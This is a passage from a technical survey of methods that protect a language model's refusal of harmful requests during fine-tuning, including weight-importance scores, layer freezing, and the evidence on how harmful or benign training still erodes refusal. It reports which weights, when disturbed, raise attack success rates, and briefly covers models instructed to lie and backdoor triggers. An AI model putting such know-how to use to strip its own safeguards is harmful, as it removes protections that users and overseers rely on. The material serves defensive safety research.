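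Work on outright lying has focused on attention heads, the separate units within a model's attention layers. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about facts it could normally state correctly. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced false answers to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. *The Point of No Return* (2026) found small sets of heads that support a model's commitment to deceive while it reasons. Heads selected in a bluffing task also affected other kinds of deception.

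All of these studies alter a model to change its behavior. None of them scores weights by their importance to truthfulness and then protects them while the model learns something else, so they don't show whether importance-weighted protection could keep a truthful model from learning to deceive.

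## Estimating importance from behavior instead of task loss

To protect refusal, a developer can measure how much each weight matters to it by looking for weights whose changes would make the model answer harmful requests. This measurement can use example prompts, a copy of the model without safety training, or a second model that judges answers.

The strongest results so far come from using a judge. In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored every weight this way and fine-tuned only the 10% with the lowest scores. The attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose by about one point, compared with ten when they trained a random 10%.

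### Fisher scores aimed at safety

The smallest change to EWC would be to compute its Fisher values from refusals instead of task answers. Two recent methods sound similar, but it is unclear whether either does this.

The first is AlignGuard-LoRA, from Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix F for each layer that LoRA changes, then finds the directions in which the loss is most sensitive. Each direction is a combination of weights, so the method captures some of the interactions that EWC's diagonal ignores. A projection P onto the most sensitive directions splits the LoRA update ΔW in two:

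ΔW = PΔW + (I − P)ΔW

The penalty on the first part is λ‖F^½ PΔW‖². If two directions have Fisher values of 9 and 1, a move of 0.1 adds 0.09λ along the first and 0.01λ along the second. The rest of the update has a separate penalty, and two further terms penalize overlap between the parts.

Das and colleagues are unclear about which data F comes from. They define it from the task loss in the main text and later explain that it does not use "alignment-only gradients", but an appendix refers to "alignment-sensitive tokens". If the main text is right, the scores come from the task and protect refusal only where refusal and the task depend on the same directions. They report that the two do share directions, since moving the weights along directions with high Fisher values reduced refusals the most. They call this correlation strong but give no figure for it.

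In Das and colleagues' main example, ordinary LoRA training on summarization lowered a Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 91.3% to 71.4%, while the model trained with AlignGuard-LoRA refused 92.3%. They call this a 50% reduction in the damage, although the refusal rate with AlignGuard-LoRA was slightly above where it started. One of the overlap terms also penalizes the angle between the two parts of the update, but the projection already puts them at right angles, so the term should always be zero. They nevertheless report that safety got worse when they removed it. These inconsistencies make the results hard to rely on.

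The second method, Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization, comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They tested it on guard models, which screen requests before another model sees them. The method constrains a layer's activations, the numbers it passes on, and leaves the weights themselves free. It runs 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts through the original model and finds 32 directions in which the activations vary most, with extra emphasis on the difference between the two groups. During fine-tuning it adds the penalty

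λ Σⱼ (Fⱼ · uⱼᵀ(h − h₀))²

Here uⱼ is one of the directions, h is the current activation and h₀ is the original model's activation for the same prompt. Fⱼ is the average squared activation along uⱼ, rescaled so that the average over all directions is 1. Fⱼ involves no gradient, so it is not Fisher information despite the name. Like Wanda, it gives high scores to large activations whether or not the final answer depends on them.

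Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions. Granite Guardian refused 17 of 20 harmful prompts before fine-tuning, none after fine-tuning without the penalty, and 15 after fine-tuning with it. But the model trained without the penalty replied to all 20 prompts with incoherent text, so the training had damaged much more than refusal. LlamaGuard refused only one of the 20 even before fine-tuning, probably because it is meant to label requests, not write refusals.

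A larger test on the third model, WildGuard, used four public sets of harmful requests. The ASR rose from 9.2% to 17.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with the penalty. Pulling activations toward their original values should not make a model safer than the original, so the penalty must have done something besides preserve the old behavior. Hossain and colleagues suggest that it sharpened the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. They report no run with equal weights for all directions, so the contribution of the Fⱼ values is unknown.

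### Comparing a chat model with its base

Developers often release both a chat model and the base model it came from. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the difference between their weights as a record of what safety training changed:

d = θ_aligned − θ_base

Their method splits the fine-tuning update into a part along d and a part perpendicular to it, and penalizes the squared size of the perpendicular part instead of scoring individual weights. The reasoning is that moving further along d, or some way back, does little harm, while even small moves in harmful perpendicular directions quickly weaken refusal. The method needs no safety examples, but d contains everything that changed between the two models, including how to follow instructions and take turns in a conversation.

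Yang and colleagues mainly tested fine-tuning on data contaminated with harmful examples. The table shows results from training on 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful and the rest were news articles to sort by topic. The arrows point from the results of ordinary fine-tuning to those of AsFT.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.6 → 4.0 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
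| Llama-3-8B | 73.6 → 15.2 | 90.3 → 92.3 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 49.2 → 5.2 | 90.3 → 87.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.0 → 6.0 | 88.3 → 86.6 |

When the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers only 2.4% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, and AsFT lowered this to 1.6%. There is therefore good evidence that the method helps with contaminated data, but little that it helps with benign data.

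It is less certain that the method works because of the direction d. A model has billions of weights, so almost any update is nearly at right angles to one fixed direction. Yang and colleagues found that the cosine between d and updates learned from harmful data averaged 0.0006, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means a right angle. If the method treats d as a single vector, as this measurement does, its penalty covers practically the whole update and is almost the same as a uniform penalty on all weight changes.

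Their control experiment doesn't rule this out. Penalizing only the part of the update along d failed to reduce unsafe answers, but that part is so small that restraining it would make little difference in any case. A uniform penalty would have been a better control, but none of their six baselines uses one.

AsFT has the practical advantage that its penalty strength is easy to set. Any λ from 0.1 to 10 worked on several datasets, and accuracy fell only above 10. For models without a public base version, Yang and colleagues used harmful examples to find the directions to avoid. This was less effective, lowering the average share of unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0%.

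### Rating the model's own answers

Qi and colleagues call their score the Expected Safety Impact (ESI). It starts from an average safety rating:

S(θ) = average over x and y of s(y)

Here x runs over harmful requests and y over the model's own answers. The rating s(y) is the probability a judge model assigns to the answer being safe. If a model gave three answers rated 0.99, 0.97 and 0.20, S would be their average, 0.72.

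The ordinary loss on recorded refusals falls when the model gives their exact words a higher probability, whereas S rises when the model's own answers become safer, however it phrases them. Importance estimates based on S should therefore depend less on how the explanation in a long refusal is worded.

For a small change Δθ to the weights, the change in S is approximately

ΔS ≈ Σᵢ (∂S/∂θᵢ) Δθᵢ

The effect of each weight therefore depends on its gradient and on how far it moves. Nobody knows the second quantity before fine-tuning, so every score has to assume something about it. Using the gradient alone amounts to assuming that all weights move equally far. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight's own value, which is right for deletion. ESI multiplies it by a standard deviation σ:

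ESIᵢ = |σ(θᵢ) · ∂S/∂θᵢ|

Suppose σ is 0.02 for two weights. The first has a value of 0.001 and a gradient of 0.8, and the second has a value of 0.05 and a gradient of 0.1. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the value, which gives 0.0008 and 0.005, so the second weight ranks higher. ESI multiplies the gradient by σ, which gives 0.016 and 0.002, so the first ranks higher. Unlike SNIP, ESI can also give a high score to a weight that is exactly zero.

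Qi and colleagues compute σ from a single released model file, with no record of its training. Each weight has only one value in that file, so σ must describe the spread of a group of weights. They don't define the group, but they argue that weights are distributed differently across modules and layers, which suggests that they use the spread within each weight matrix. All the weights in a matrix would then share one σ, so it would affect only comparisons between matrices.

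The spread of the weights, σ, also may not predict how far fine-tuning will move them. The size of Adam's updates doesn't depend on σ, and Qi and colleagues don't compare σ with how far the weights moved in their experiments.

### Passing gradients through the judge

Computing ∂S/∂θᵢ is harder than computing the gradient of an ordinary loss. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a tiny change to a weight usually leaves every token, and therefore the rating, unchanged. When a token does change, the rating jumps, so there is no useful gradient in either case.

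Qi and colleagues get around this with a standard technique called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. If a program adds a certain kind of random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, it selects each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities require. The relaxation keeps the noise but replaces the pick with a softmax:

ỹ = softmax((l + g) / τ)

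Here l is the list of logits, g is the noise and τ is a temperature. Suppose the logit plus noise is 2 for one token and 1 for another. Ordinary sampling picks the first. The relaxed version gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27 at τ = 1, and 0.993 and 0.007 at τ = 0.2. These shares change smoothly with the weights, so they have gradients.

A low temperature keeps the blend close to real text but can make the gradient small. In this example, the gradient of the first token's share with respect to its own logit falls from 0.20 at τ = 1 to 0.03 at τ = 0.2.

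The judge then has to read these blended tokens, and its vocabulary may differ from the model's. Qi and colleagues build a matrix M with one row for each of the judge's tokens and one column for each of the model's. An entry is 1 if the two tokens stand for exactly the same text and 0 otherwise. Multiplying M by ỹ moves each share to the matching token in the judge's vocabulary. The chain rule gives the gradient for N sampled answers:

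∇S ≈ (1/N) Σₙ (∂P_judge/∂ỹₙ) · M · (∂ỹₙ/∂θ)

The first factor describes how the judge's rating changes with the blended tokens, and the last describes how those tokens change with the model's weights.

Exact matching loses some information. If the model has a single token for "unlawful" and the judge splits the word in two, the column for that token is all zeros, and the judge receives nothing in its place. This shouldn't matter much when both models come from the same family. The judge in most of the experiments was Llama-Guard-3-8B, which Meta built from a Llama model.

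### Disturbing the highest-scoring weights

To test the scores, Qi and colleagues added random noise to the highest-scoring weights and measured how many more harmful requests the model answered. They computed the scores with AdvBench requests and tested on the 400 text requests in HarmBench and on WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised with tricks people have used to get around refusals. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a successful attack.

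The table shows the HarmBench ASR after they disturbed 1% of the weights, chosen at random, by SNIP or by ESI.

| Model | Undisturbed | Random | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 15.3% | 15.6% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3-70B, chat | 16.2% | 16.9% | 42.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 13.0% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 55.1% | 55.1% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, chat | 3.2% | 3.5% | 9.8% | 24.2% |
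| Qwen3-235B-A22B, chat | 9.1% | 9.4% | 15.4% | 33.1% |

In every model, disturbing the weights ranked highest by ESI did more damage than disturbing those ranked highest by SNIP. In Llama-3-8B, disturbing the top 0.1% by ESI raised the ASR to 42.4%, more than disturbing the top 1% by SNIP did. Three other scores, including Wanda and the size of the ordinary loss gradient, did slightly worse than SNIP on this model.

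GPT-4o's grading makes these results more convincing than a search for refusal phrases would. A model that could no longer write would not get a 5, so the disturbed models must still have been able to carry out many of the requests. But Qi and colleagues don't report the models' task accuracy, so many of the disturbed weights may also matter to ordinary tasks, as Wei and colleagues found for refusal weights.

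The comparison also favors ESI in one respect, because the noise shifts weights, as fine-tuning does, while SNIP is designed for deleting them. It doesn't show which part of ESI causes the improvement. ESI replaces the loss with a judge's rating and the weight's value with σ, and none of the other scores makes only one of these changes.

The location of the highest-scoring weights depended on the kind of model. In ordinary models, many were in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices, which determine what information passes from one token to another. Other models, including the two Qwen3 models in the table, divide each MLP into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. In these models, the high-scoring weights were mostly in the experts of the later layers. Protecting the same layers in every model would therefore miss many high-scoring weights.

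### Training only the weights with low scores

Qi and colleagues built two tuning methods on ESI. One of them, Safety Preserving Adaptation, teaches a new task to a chat model that already refuses harmful requests. In its general form, it freezes the weights with the highest ESI scores and trains the rest. The experiments were much stricter, training only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores.

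They tested it on three chat models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They trained each model on three tasks separately: solving GSM8K word problems, sorting news articles by topic, and answering medical questions. Training lasted 1,000 steps and used no harmful data. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K.

| Weights trained | GSM8K accuracy | HarmBench ASR | WildJailbreak ASR |
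|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
| Random 10% | 77.8% | 26.1% | 47.1% |
| 10% chosen by RSN-Tune | 77.5% | 24.6% | 45.3% |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 78.0% | 15.6% | 32.3% |

Across all nine combinations of model and task, training a random 10% raised the HarmBench ASR by 8.8 to 11.4 points, while training the lowest 10% by ESI raised it by 0.1 to 1.1 points. On WildJailbreak, the increases were 15.3 to 17.8 points for the random 10% and 1.7 to 2.0 points for the lowest 10%. Qi and colleagues summarize the loss of safety from training the lowest 10% as within 1%, which is about right for HarmBench but too low for WildJailbreak.

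This is good evidence that the scores matter, because both versions trained the same number of weights and learned the tasks equally well. The scores also mattered more than in Shen and colleagues' honesty experiments, where freezing weights at random gave most of the protection. Here, the ASR still rose substantially when a random 90% of the weights were frozen, and choosing which weights to freeze by ESI prevented about nine tenths of that rise.

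The other baseline, RSN-Tune, adds little. Qi and colleagues describe it as training safety-related weights that general skills don't need. Training those weights on a new task would probably put refusal at risk.

It is also uncertain how much restricting which weights can train impairs learning. Task scores were between 0.1 and 0.7 points higher with weights selected by ESI than with weights chosen at random, so selecting by ESI did not itself lower the scores. But the comparison includes no model that could train all its weights or use ordinary LoRA. Training 10% of the weights may be enough for three fairly easy tasks, but learning a new language or a large body of facts might require more.

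Safety Enhancement Tuning takes a base model without safety training and trains only the 1% of weights with the highest ESI scores, for 100 steps, on harmful requests paired with safe answers. With one of the two safety datasets, this lowered the Llama-3-8B base model's attack success rate on HarmBench from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% lowered it to 32.7%, and training every weight lowered it to 4.0%. A separate chart of what appears to be the same experiment shows 9.1% for the weights chosen by ESI and 35.0% for the random ones, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the gap between ESI and random selection is large in both sets of results.

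Training only the top 1% of weights also left performance on GSM8K, exam questions and programming almost unchanged, while training every weight reduced it. Changing a small set of high-scoring weights is therefore enough to install most of this refusal behavior or to weaken it.

### When nearly every answer is already safe

Like the loss on confident refusals, the rating can have a very small gradient. If the judge applies a sigmoid to a logit to get the probability s that an answer is safe, the gradient of s with respect to that logit is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 for a rating of 0.5 and about 0.001 for a rating of 0.999. One borderline answer can therefore affect the scores as much as 250 answers that the judge rates as clearly safe. Small gradients in the relaxed token choices could add to this imbalance.

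If every rating were exactly 1, S would be at its maximum and its gradient would be zero. ESI would then give every weight a score of zero, although large enough changes could still destroy refusal.

The disturbance test suggests that the problem is not severe. Qwen3-30B-A3B originally complied with only 3.2% of HarmBench requests, so most of its ratings were probably close to 1. Disturbing the top 1% of weights by ESI still raised the ASR to 24.2%, compared with 3.5% for random weights. Like Wei and colleagues' refusal scores, these gradients seem to rank weights usefully even when they are small. A useful ranking helps a method that freezes a fixed share of weights. A penalty like EWC's also depends on the size of the scores, and Qi and colleagues didn't test one.

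The Qwen2.5-14B base model shows the opposite pattern. It often complies, so its ratings vary more and give larger gradients. ESI raised its ASR by 23 points, while SNIP, which relies on refusals that the model would seldom write itself, did little better than chance.

### Judges, prompts and behaviors nobody listed

The choice of judge made little difference. Qi and colleagues repeated the disturbance test with GPTFuzz, a classifier based on a different kind of language model. With 1% of the weights disturbed, the ASR differed from the Llama Guard result by at most 2.7 points, and by only 0.2 for Llama-3-8B. But both judges were trained to recognize harmful content, so they could make the same mistakes. The judge in the formula for s(y) also rates only the answer, and some answers are harmful only in light of the question, such as "Yes, that dose would be enough."

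The final grading could also hide some damage. A 4 on GPT-4o's scale means the answer contains clearly prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user asked, and the ASR counts it as a failed attack. Fine-tuning could therefore turn many refusals into partial help without raising the ASR. This limitation applies equally to the random baseline, so it doesn't explain ESI's advantage.

The choice of prompts is a more serious concern. Li, Su and colleagues found that SNIP and Wanda select noticeably different weights when given different collections of harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues computed ESI from only one collection. Their protection still carried over to new requests. Averaged over the nine experiments, it prevented 92% of the rise in ASR on HarmBench and 89% on WildJailbreak, even though the disguised requests in WildJailbreak look quite different from those in AdvBench.

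Hossain and colleagues found a possible case in which protection did not carry over. With their penalty, WildGuard's attack success rate for requests about physical harm rose from zero to 10%, which they attribute to the small number of such requests among their 80 prompts. The published rates imply that this category had ten requests, so the increase comes from a single answer. Their explanation is plausible, but one answer is very weak evidence for it.

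The gap should be wider for behaviors unrelated to harm. If a model invents a delivery address instead of admitting it doesn't know one, a judge of harmful content will probably rate the answer safe. Weights that matter only for admitting ignorance would then have almost no effect on S. A developer who wants the model to keep admitting ignorance would need a separate rating for that behavior, or honesty examples like those Shi and colleagues used for their Fisher scores.

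S also doesn't measure whether a model refuses too much. The average covers only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything would get a nearly perfect rating. Safety Enhancement Tuning trains toward safe answers, so it could make a model refuse too often. Safety Preserving Adaptation is less likely to do this, since it freezes weights instead of training the model to refuse, but it does nothing specific to keep the model willing to answer harmless questions. Qi and colleagues tested neither method on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Arithmetic and programming tests would seldom reveal excessive refusal.

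Das and colleagues included harmless prompts in their test set and found that ordinary LoRA training increased refusals of these prompts by about 1.5%. But the prompts are mostly plain factual questions, such as who discovered penicillin, which even an overcautious model would answer.

### What each method costs to run

AsFT takes the least preparation. It needs the base model's weights and some extra arithmetic during training. The method Hossain and colleagues tested keeps a full copy of the original model and runs the safety prompts through both versions throughout training. Das and colleagues report that AlignGuard-LoRA adds less than 15% to training time.

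ESI does most of its computation before training begins. The model writes answers to the harmful requests, and the gradients pass back through the judge and then through the model. For the largest models, storing a score for every weight would take too much memory. Qi and colleagues therefore estimate a cutoff from a small sample of weights, then go through the model one layer at a time and keep only the weights that score above it. They then sort this shorter list exactly. They say this method can score models with more than 70 billion weights on a single GPU. Freezing the listed weights adds no computation during fine-tuning.

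### The missing comparison with task scores

Qi and colleagues' disturbance test shows that ESI is better than several other scores at finding weights that refusal depends on. It does not show that behavior-derived scores are better than task-derived ones, because the other scores were also calculated from safety data. All of them used AdvBench requests, and SNIP used the loss on safe answers to those requests.

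A direct test would use one estimator twice, once with ordinary task examples and once with harmful requests, with everything else the same. None of the papers on these four methods reports such a test. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also lacks a baseline that trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest task scores. This baseline might do better than choosing weights at random, since some weights matter to both refusal and ordinary tasks. If it came close to ESI, much of the benefit would come from avoiding weights that are important in general, and a developer could get most of the protection without safety data.

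If the same test used a penalty, confident refusals could have much smaller scores, so the same λ would give them a weaker penalty. It would be fairer to adjust λ separately for each model until both learn the new task equally well, and then compare how many harmful requests each one answers.

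## What happens when safety-critical weights are frozen

Even if a developer correctly identifies the weights that refusal depends on, freezing them preserves refusal only if training can't remove it by changing the other weights. In 2024, Wei and colleagues found that training usually can remove refusal this way.

They froze the weights with the highest safety scores in Llama-2-7B-chat, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, with no harmful examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on plain harmful requests.

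| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing two thirds of the weights more than halved the attack success rate after training on ten examples, but lowered it by only five percentage points after training on 100.

The 9.6% row is the most informative. If Wei and colleagues ranked the weights by the same scores as before, the frozen group includes all of the 2.4% whose deletion raised the ASR from zero to 92%. Freezing it made almost no difference, even with ten examples. Keeping these weights intact is not enough to preserve refusal, even though refusal fails without them.

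The benefit of freezing 67% of the weights may not come from the scores either. There was no comparison with freezing a random 67%, and with so few weights left to train, freezing any 67% might have slowed the damage.

### Freezing the layers below the point of recovery

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on six chat models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they trained the models on harmful requests with compliant answers and froze whole layers instead of individually scored weights.

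To choose the layers, they first fine-tuned each model without protection until it stopped refusing. They then ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations (its internal state) with the original model's, and let the damaged model's remaining layers finish the computation. They repeated this for every new token.

If replacing a layer's state with the original model's makes the damaged model refuse, the layers above it can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input. The damage that matters should therefore lie at or below that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the state at layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful requests, while replacing it at layer 15 restored 77–91%. The restoration depth is the shallowest tested layer that restored at least half of the refusals recovered by replacing the last layer's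 state. As a control, inserting the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt restored almost no refusals.

Lee and colleagues then went back to the original models, froze every layer up to about this depth, and repeated the harmful training. In Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17, which includes layer 15. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network. The table shows the results after training on 100 harmful examples, with ranges over three runs. The unsafe rates come from Llama Guard.

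| Model | Layers frozen | Explicit refusals with freeze | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 88–96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
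| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The six original models explicitly refused at least 91% of the requests, but these refusals disappeared despite the freeze. The freeze still lowered the unsafe rate in all six models, and the control had little of this effect outside Qwen, so the choice of layers mattered.

The two measures disagree because some replies contained no standard refusal phrase but still didn't help the user. These made up 7% of replies without the freeze and 30% with it. Two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and called it illegal and unethical. Counting refusal phrases therefore exaggerates the loss of safety, although most replies were still unsafe in every model except OLMo-2-13B.

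The same paper also tested an earlier defense from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), which freezes a group of middle layers that help a model tell malicious requests from normal ones. With those layers frozen, the four models tested explicitly refused at most 19% of requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. According to Lee and colleagues, the original evaluation used ordinary instructions or data that planted a hidden trigger, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

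### How the damage moves

After the failed freeze, Lee and colleagues measured the restoration depth again. In Llama-3.1-8B, it had moved from layer 15 to layers 27–28. Supplying the original state at layers 18, 21 or 24 no longer restored refusal.

Some upward movement was inevitable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Replacing their output changes nothing, so any recovery has to start above them. In the other five models, the new depth was between two and nine layers above the last frozen one. In one unprotected run of OLMo-2-7B, the depth was already at layer 18, the same as after the freeze. The large jump is therefore a result for Llama alone.

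A reverse test supports the Llama result. Inserting the damaged model's state into the original model at layer 28 lowered the refusal rate from 93–95% to zero. Inserting the state from a model trained on harmless data left the rate at 78–85%.

Training without a freeze also changed Llama's upper layers, but they could still produce a refusal when they received the original state from layer 15. When the lower layers were frozen, training changed the upper layers in a way that removed refusal. The first measurement correctly located the damage from training without a freeze, but it didn't show where damage would occur once the lower layers were frozen.

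Freezing more layers did not reliably solve the problem. With only one layer left to train, four of the six models explicitly refused at most 13% of requests. OLMo-2-7B refused 66–73% and OLMo-2-13B refused 90–96%, so freezing all but one layer can work in some models. It also kept Qwen's unsafe rate at 3% or less, even though Qwen rarely refused explicitly.

### Small amounts of harmful data

The freeze worked much better when the data contained only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples of a legitimate task with different shares of harmful examples mixed in. The table shows how often the model explicitly refused harmful requests afterwards.

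| Harmful share | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

With 5% contamination, the model with frozen layers kept most of its refusals, and its unsafe rate was 8–16%, compared with 78–94% without the freeze. The control shows that this protection came from the choice of layers, not just from training fewer of them. At 15% contamination, the model lost most of its refusals even with the freeze, but its unsafe rate was still lower, at 42–66% compared with 82–98%.

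The model kept most of its improvement on the task when its safety parameters were frozen, although *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes such freezing as inherently limiting a model's ability to adapt. With 5% contamination, the loss on unseen task examples fell from 1.94 to 1.52–1.56 with the freeze and to 1.44–1.53 without it.

Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is accidentally a few percent harmful. That is reasonable for a dataset of 100 examples, but 5% of 10,000 examples would be 500 harmful ones, and they never used more than 100. When they trained Llama on harmful examples alone, freezing worked with five or ten but failed with 25, so the number of harmful examples may matter more than their share.

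The freeze had mixed results when the other models were trained on small, entirely harmful datasets. With 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B refused 95–98% of requests with the freeze and 10–18% without it. Tulu refused 21–52% with the freeze and at most 5% without it. Qwen refused 33–60% with the freeze, but it also refused 26–35% with only the control freeze. With ten examples, both freezes preserved most of Yi's refusals, so the location of the frozen layers made little difference. OLMo-2-13B mostly kept refusing after five or ten examples even without a freeze, so the freeze had little to prevent.

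### Why other weights can take over

Changes to different weights can have the same effect on a model's output. Suppose the strength of a refusal is the product of two weights in successive layers. If the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, the strength is 6. Training could reduce it to 1.5 by lowering the first weight to 0.5. If the first weight is frozen, lowering the second to 0.75 has the same effect.

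With many weights, freezing the most important ones slows the change. Let m be the gap between the logits for "Sorry" and "Sure" at the start of a reply. For a small weight change,

Δm ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δθᵢ

where gᵢ is the rate at which m changes with weight i. When training pushes the model toward "Sure", each step of plain gradient descent lowers m in proportion to the sum of gᵢ² over the weights that are free to move. If the frozen weights account for a share f of the full sum, reaching the same gap takes about 1/(1 − f) times as many steps. That is twice as many for f = 0.5, ten times as many for f = 0.9 and 100 times as many for f = 0.99.

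Good importance scores can therefore greatly delay the loss of refusal but not prevent it. This fits the Llama results, where freezing preserved refusal when there were few harmful examples but not when there were more. The calculation is only a rough guide, since the rates change during training and optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's step. Lee and colleagues also found that as they froze more of Llama, the average change in each weight matrix still in training rose to 1.57 times the change in the unrestricted run.

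Poppi and colleagues looked for replacement weights. They froze the weights that their shift-based score had linked to safety in several languages, repeated the harmful fine-tuning, and scored the weights again. The new set did not overlap with the old one, which is expected because a weight that doesn't move always gets a shift-based score of zero.

The better evidence comes from copying each set of changed weights into the original model. For Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, the share of English replies that two judges both considered harmful rose from zero to 31.7% with the first set and 30.5% with the second. The overlaps that Poppi and colleagues report imply that the second set contained about 20% of the model's weights, compared with 9% for the first. The replacement set was about as effective, but it may have needed more weights.

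*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested redundancy without trying to locate any safety weights. It restricted the training of Llama-3.1-8B so that each weight matrix could change its response to only one random combination of its inputs. In all eight trials, each with different random combinations, harmful training still made the model give harmful replies to more than 65% of harmful requests. If only a few combinations could undo refusal, random choices would rarely have found them.

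### Limiting distance instead of freezing

Lu and colleagues tested whether a penalty on every weight would block these alternative routes. They trained on harmful examples while penalizing the distance between the current and original weights. The penalty kept this distance below 1, whereas unpenalized training on a harmless task, judging whether movie reviews are positive, moved the weights by more than 2.

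Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful training, the model's distance from its starting point fell from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is safe.

Lu and colleagues list EWC among the defenses that limit this distance, but their penalty used no Fisher values and treated all weights equally. In the earlier two-weight example, their penalty would be the same for moving either weight by a given amount, while EWC with safety scores would penalize moving the second weight 80 times as much as the first.

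The experiment therefore shows that distance alone is a poor measure of safety, but it doesn't test whether Fisher-weighted distance is better. The experiment used only one penalty strength, and a stronger penalty would have kept the weights closer to the original. The harmless run had no penalty, so it doesn't show that learning the review task requires a distance of 2. Lu and colleagues' remedy constrains the model's final internal state on harmful requests instead of its weights.

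The freezing tests don't rule out EWC either, because EWC restrains every weight with an importance score above zero. If the replacement weights have moderate scores, a strong penalty could slow changes to them too, though the model would then learn the new task less well.

### Freezing during benign fine-tuning

Freezing weights guided by Expected Safety Impact, described in the previous section, kept the rise in ASR to about one point during benign fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned on benign data, but their ASR was 89% even with two thirds of the weights frozen. The two experiments differed in several ways.

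One factor is what the new data rewards. Qi and colleagues trained on three narrow tasks, such as solving word problems. Any damage to refusal was a side effect, and causing the same damage through the unfrozen weights would not have made the model better at those tasks. Harmful examples reward compliance directly, so training keeps changing the unfrozen weights until the model complies. Alpaca probably falls in between. Its requests are harmless, but they cover many subjects and nearly always receive a helpful answer, which could teach the model to comply in general.

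In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this after training a safety-tuned model on 100 Alpaca examples. They translated each layer's internal state into token scores, as if it were the last layer, and compared the scores for words that begin a refusal with those for words that begin a compliant answer. The refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, as they had before training. But the compliance scores rose earlier and ended higher, so the model complied.

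If the same thing happened in Wei and colleagues' test, the frozen weights could have kept supporting refusal while training strengthened compliance through the free weights, until compliance outweighed refusal. This is only a possible explanation, because Guo and colleagues did not freeze any weights. If it is correct, protecting only the weights that support refusal would not be enough, because training can also overcome refusal through weights that originally had little to do with it.

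Qi and colleagues also trained only 10% of the weights, while Wei and colleagues left at least a third free. Even when Qi and colleagues chose the free weights at random, the ASR on Llama-3-8B reached only 26%, so there was much less damage to prevent. They also used a different score and a stricter definition of a successful attack. Either difference could make their protection look better, and neither experiment separates these causes.

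Training on harmful data would be a harder test of Expected Safety Impact. Qi and colleagues used no harmful data during task training, while all of Lee and colleagues' freezing tests included some. Llama's results with whole-layer freezing suggest that protection against the side effects of benign training might still work with a few harmful examples in the data, but not with many.

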